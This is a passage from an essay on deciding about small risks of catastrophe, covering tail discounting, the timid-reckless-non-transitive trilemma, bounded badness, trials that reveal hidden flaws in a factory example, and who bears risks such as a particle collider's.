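Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which they call *tail discounting*. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and leaves out a fixed fraction at each end, except to break ties. Splitting the fire among 20 machines no longer helps, because the 20 possible fires together still make up the same share of the worst outcomes. A company could handle repeated trials by applying the rule to the whole series.

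But any sharp threshold leads to strange choices near it. Suppose the rule ignores the worst 10 in a million outcomes. One trial has a 9 in a million chance of killing a million people, and another has an 11 in a million chance of killing one person. The rule ignores all of the first risk but only most of the second, so someone who follows it will choose the trial that might kill a million people.

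Ignoring a tiny risk is often a sensible way to save effort when the possible loss is also modest, because probability times loss is then small. But someone has to consider the loss to know that.

### Every answer has a serious cost

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no theory avoids all these problems. In their example, someone about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years. This seems a good trade. So does the next one, for 100 years at about 99.8%, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

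There are three ways to respond:

- A *timid* theory permits refusing one of the trades, even though the prize is vastly larger and the probability only slightly lower.
- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- A *non-transitive* theory treats each ticket as better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

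The same problem arises for losses. A certain loss of one factory seems better than a 99.9% chance of losing ten, which seems better than a 99.8% chance of losing a hundred. Continuing in this way leads to the conclusion that losing one factory for certain is better than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of a sufficiently enormous loss. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) uses "fanaticism" for the view that people should make significant sacrifices for such tiny changes in probability.

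Someone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how bad a loss can be has to accept that, for any given gain in information, even a tiny chance of a large enough loss outweighs it. They also face the puzzle of the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so they must rank it above every prize it can pay. A reckless person, who prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite good to any certain good, will also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite good.

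Setting a limit on how bad things can get avoids these results but creates others. Suppose the badness of n billion deaths is n/(n + 1), which never reaches 1. One billion certain deaths then score 0.5, while a 50% chance of 100 billion deaths scores about 0.495. A planner using this scale would choose the gamble, although it kills 50 times as many people on average. Terrible events in other galaxies could also bring the universe so close to the limit that destroying the Earth would hardly make it worse.

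Being unsure which theory is right may not help. Suppose someone thinks there is probably a limit on how bad things can get, but gives a 1% chance to a theory without one. If they combine the theories by taking a weighted average, as some philosophers recommend, the average has no limit either. Beckstead and Thomas treat this as a problem for that way of combining theories and as a reason why recklessness is hard to escape.

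Denying transitivity is no easier to accept, since there may then be no best option. Beckstead and Thomas don't settle on any of the three.

The choice between these theories makes little difference for most dangerous trials. The factory has a limited value, and its managers are comparing risks such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. If a trial could end humanity, it still seems most workable to assume a very large but finite loss, because people can vary the number and see how the decision changes. However, the decision may then depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

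### When not knowing is also dangerous

In some cases, nobody has to settle how bad the loss would be. Suppose the company already uses a method with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would eventually burn down the factory. If the flaw exists, a trial has a 50% chance of finding it, and the company could then fix it. The trial also has a 0.01% chance of burning down the factory, whether or not the flaw exists.

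Let r be the risk from not knowing, t the trial's own risk, and d the chance that the trial finds the flaw. The total risk with the trial is:

t + (1 − t) · (1 − d) · r

With the trial, the total risk is 0.01% + 99.99% × 50% × 1%, or about 0.51%, just over half the 1% risk without it. The trial would still reduce the total risk if its own risk were 50 times as high, since the break-even value of t is just over 0.5%.

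If the loss is L, the expected harm is 0.01 × L without the trial and about 0.0051 × L with it, so the trial is better however large L is. Someone who follows the lexical rule should also run the trial, because it lowers the total probability of loss. But a strict ban on any trial that could cause ruin would leave the company with the 1% risk.

This doesn't make the trial the best choice. A simulation with no risk of fire leaves a total risk of (1 − s) × 1%, where s is the chance that it finds the flaw. It beats the trial if s is above about 49%:

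| Plan | Total risk of losing the factory |
|---|---|
| Carry on without looking | 1% |
| Simulation that finds the flaw 40% of the time | 0.60% |
| Trial that finds it 50% of the time | 0.51% |
| Simulation that finds it 60% of the time | 0.40% |
| The 40% simulation, then the trial | 0.31% |

The last row assumes that the trial is just as likely to find a flaw that the simulation missed. If the simulation finds every flaw that the trial would, the trial adds only its own risk.

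If the company can also stop using the method, the size of the loss matters again, because stopping has a different kind of cost. With a factory worth 1,000,000, a risk of 0.51% is an expected loss of about 5,100. The company should stop if stopping costs less than that, and otherwise run the trial, assuming it has no better test. Under the lexical rule, it should stop whatever the cost, if stopping removes the risk.

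The comparison also depends on the estimate of what happens without the trial, and people who want to run the trial have a reason to exaggerate that danger. If the hidden flaw had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing, the trial would raise the total risk from 0.01% to about 0.015%. The two losses must be of the same kind as well. Avoiding a 1% chance of a local crop failure doesn't justify a 0.01% chance of destroying the world's food supply just because 1% is larger.

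Ignorance about asteroids can be dangerous. Parson gives an estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year on average from impacts, nearly all from the largest and rarest ones. When Posner wrote, about $4 million a year was spent on assessing and avoiding the danger. New telescopes could find more asteroids without making an impact more likely, so they are a safer way to learn about a possible unrecoverable loss. Knowledge from the collider would not obviously protect people from anything, so the benefits that might justify its risk, such as a better understanding of the universe, have to be valued for their own sake.

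### Who bears the risk and who gains the knowledge

In the example so far, the company gets all the gains from its trial and bears all the losses from a fire. If a fire would also destroy neighbouring homes worth 9,000,000, a trial with a 1 in 100,000 risk of fire is worth about 40 to the company but costs the neighbours 90 on average. Counting the neighbours' losses lowers the break-even probability of fire from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 200,000, so a company that considers only its own losses will accept up to ten times too much risk.

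At a risk of 1 in a million, the trial is worth about 49 to the company and costs the neighbours 9. The company could pay them 20 in advance, and both sides would expect to gain. But a payment that covers the average loss doesn't give the company a right to impose the risk. The neighbours may value their homes at more than the market price, or not trust the company's estimate of the risk, and they can protect themselves only if they are free to refuse.

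Taleb and colleagues make a similar complaint about genetically modified crops. They argue that the executives who decide to sell the crops have a financial reason to care about quarterly profits, while the public and its descendants would suffer the harm from any mistake. They accept that a person may "bet the farm", but hold policymakers to a stricter standard because they are risking other people's lives.

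The gains were easier to share, because anyone can read the collider's published results. John Huth, who chaired Harvard's physics department, told The Harvard Crimson that the collider might provide insight into the early universe and the extremely dense matter in black holes. But people disagree about how much such knowledge is worth. Parson observes that some see the search for fundamental knowledge as one of humanity's noblest aims, while others would rather see more restraint. A physicist who has spent a career on the question may therefore accept a risk that a farmer on another continent would refuse.

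They can't each have their way, because the collider either runs or doesn't, and a disaster would kill them both. Parson therefore argues that the choice has to be collective, and that science is properly subject to public control when it uses public money and puts the public at risk. Even a worldwide vote would leave out people not yet born, who can't consent to the risk and would lose their whole lives in a disaster.
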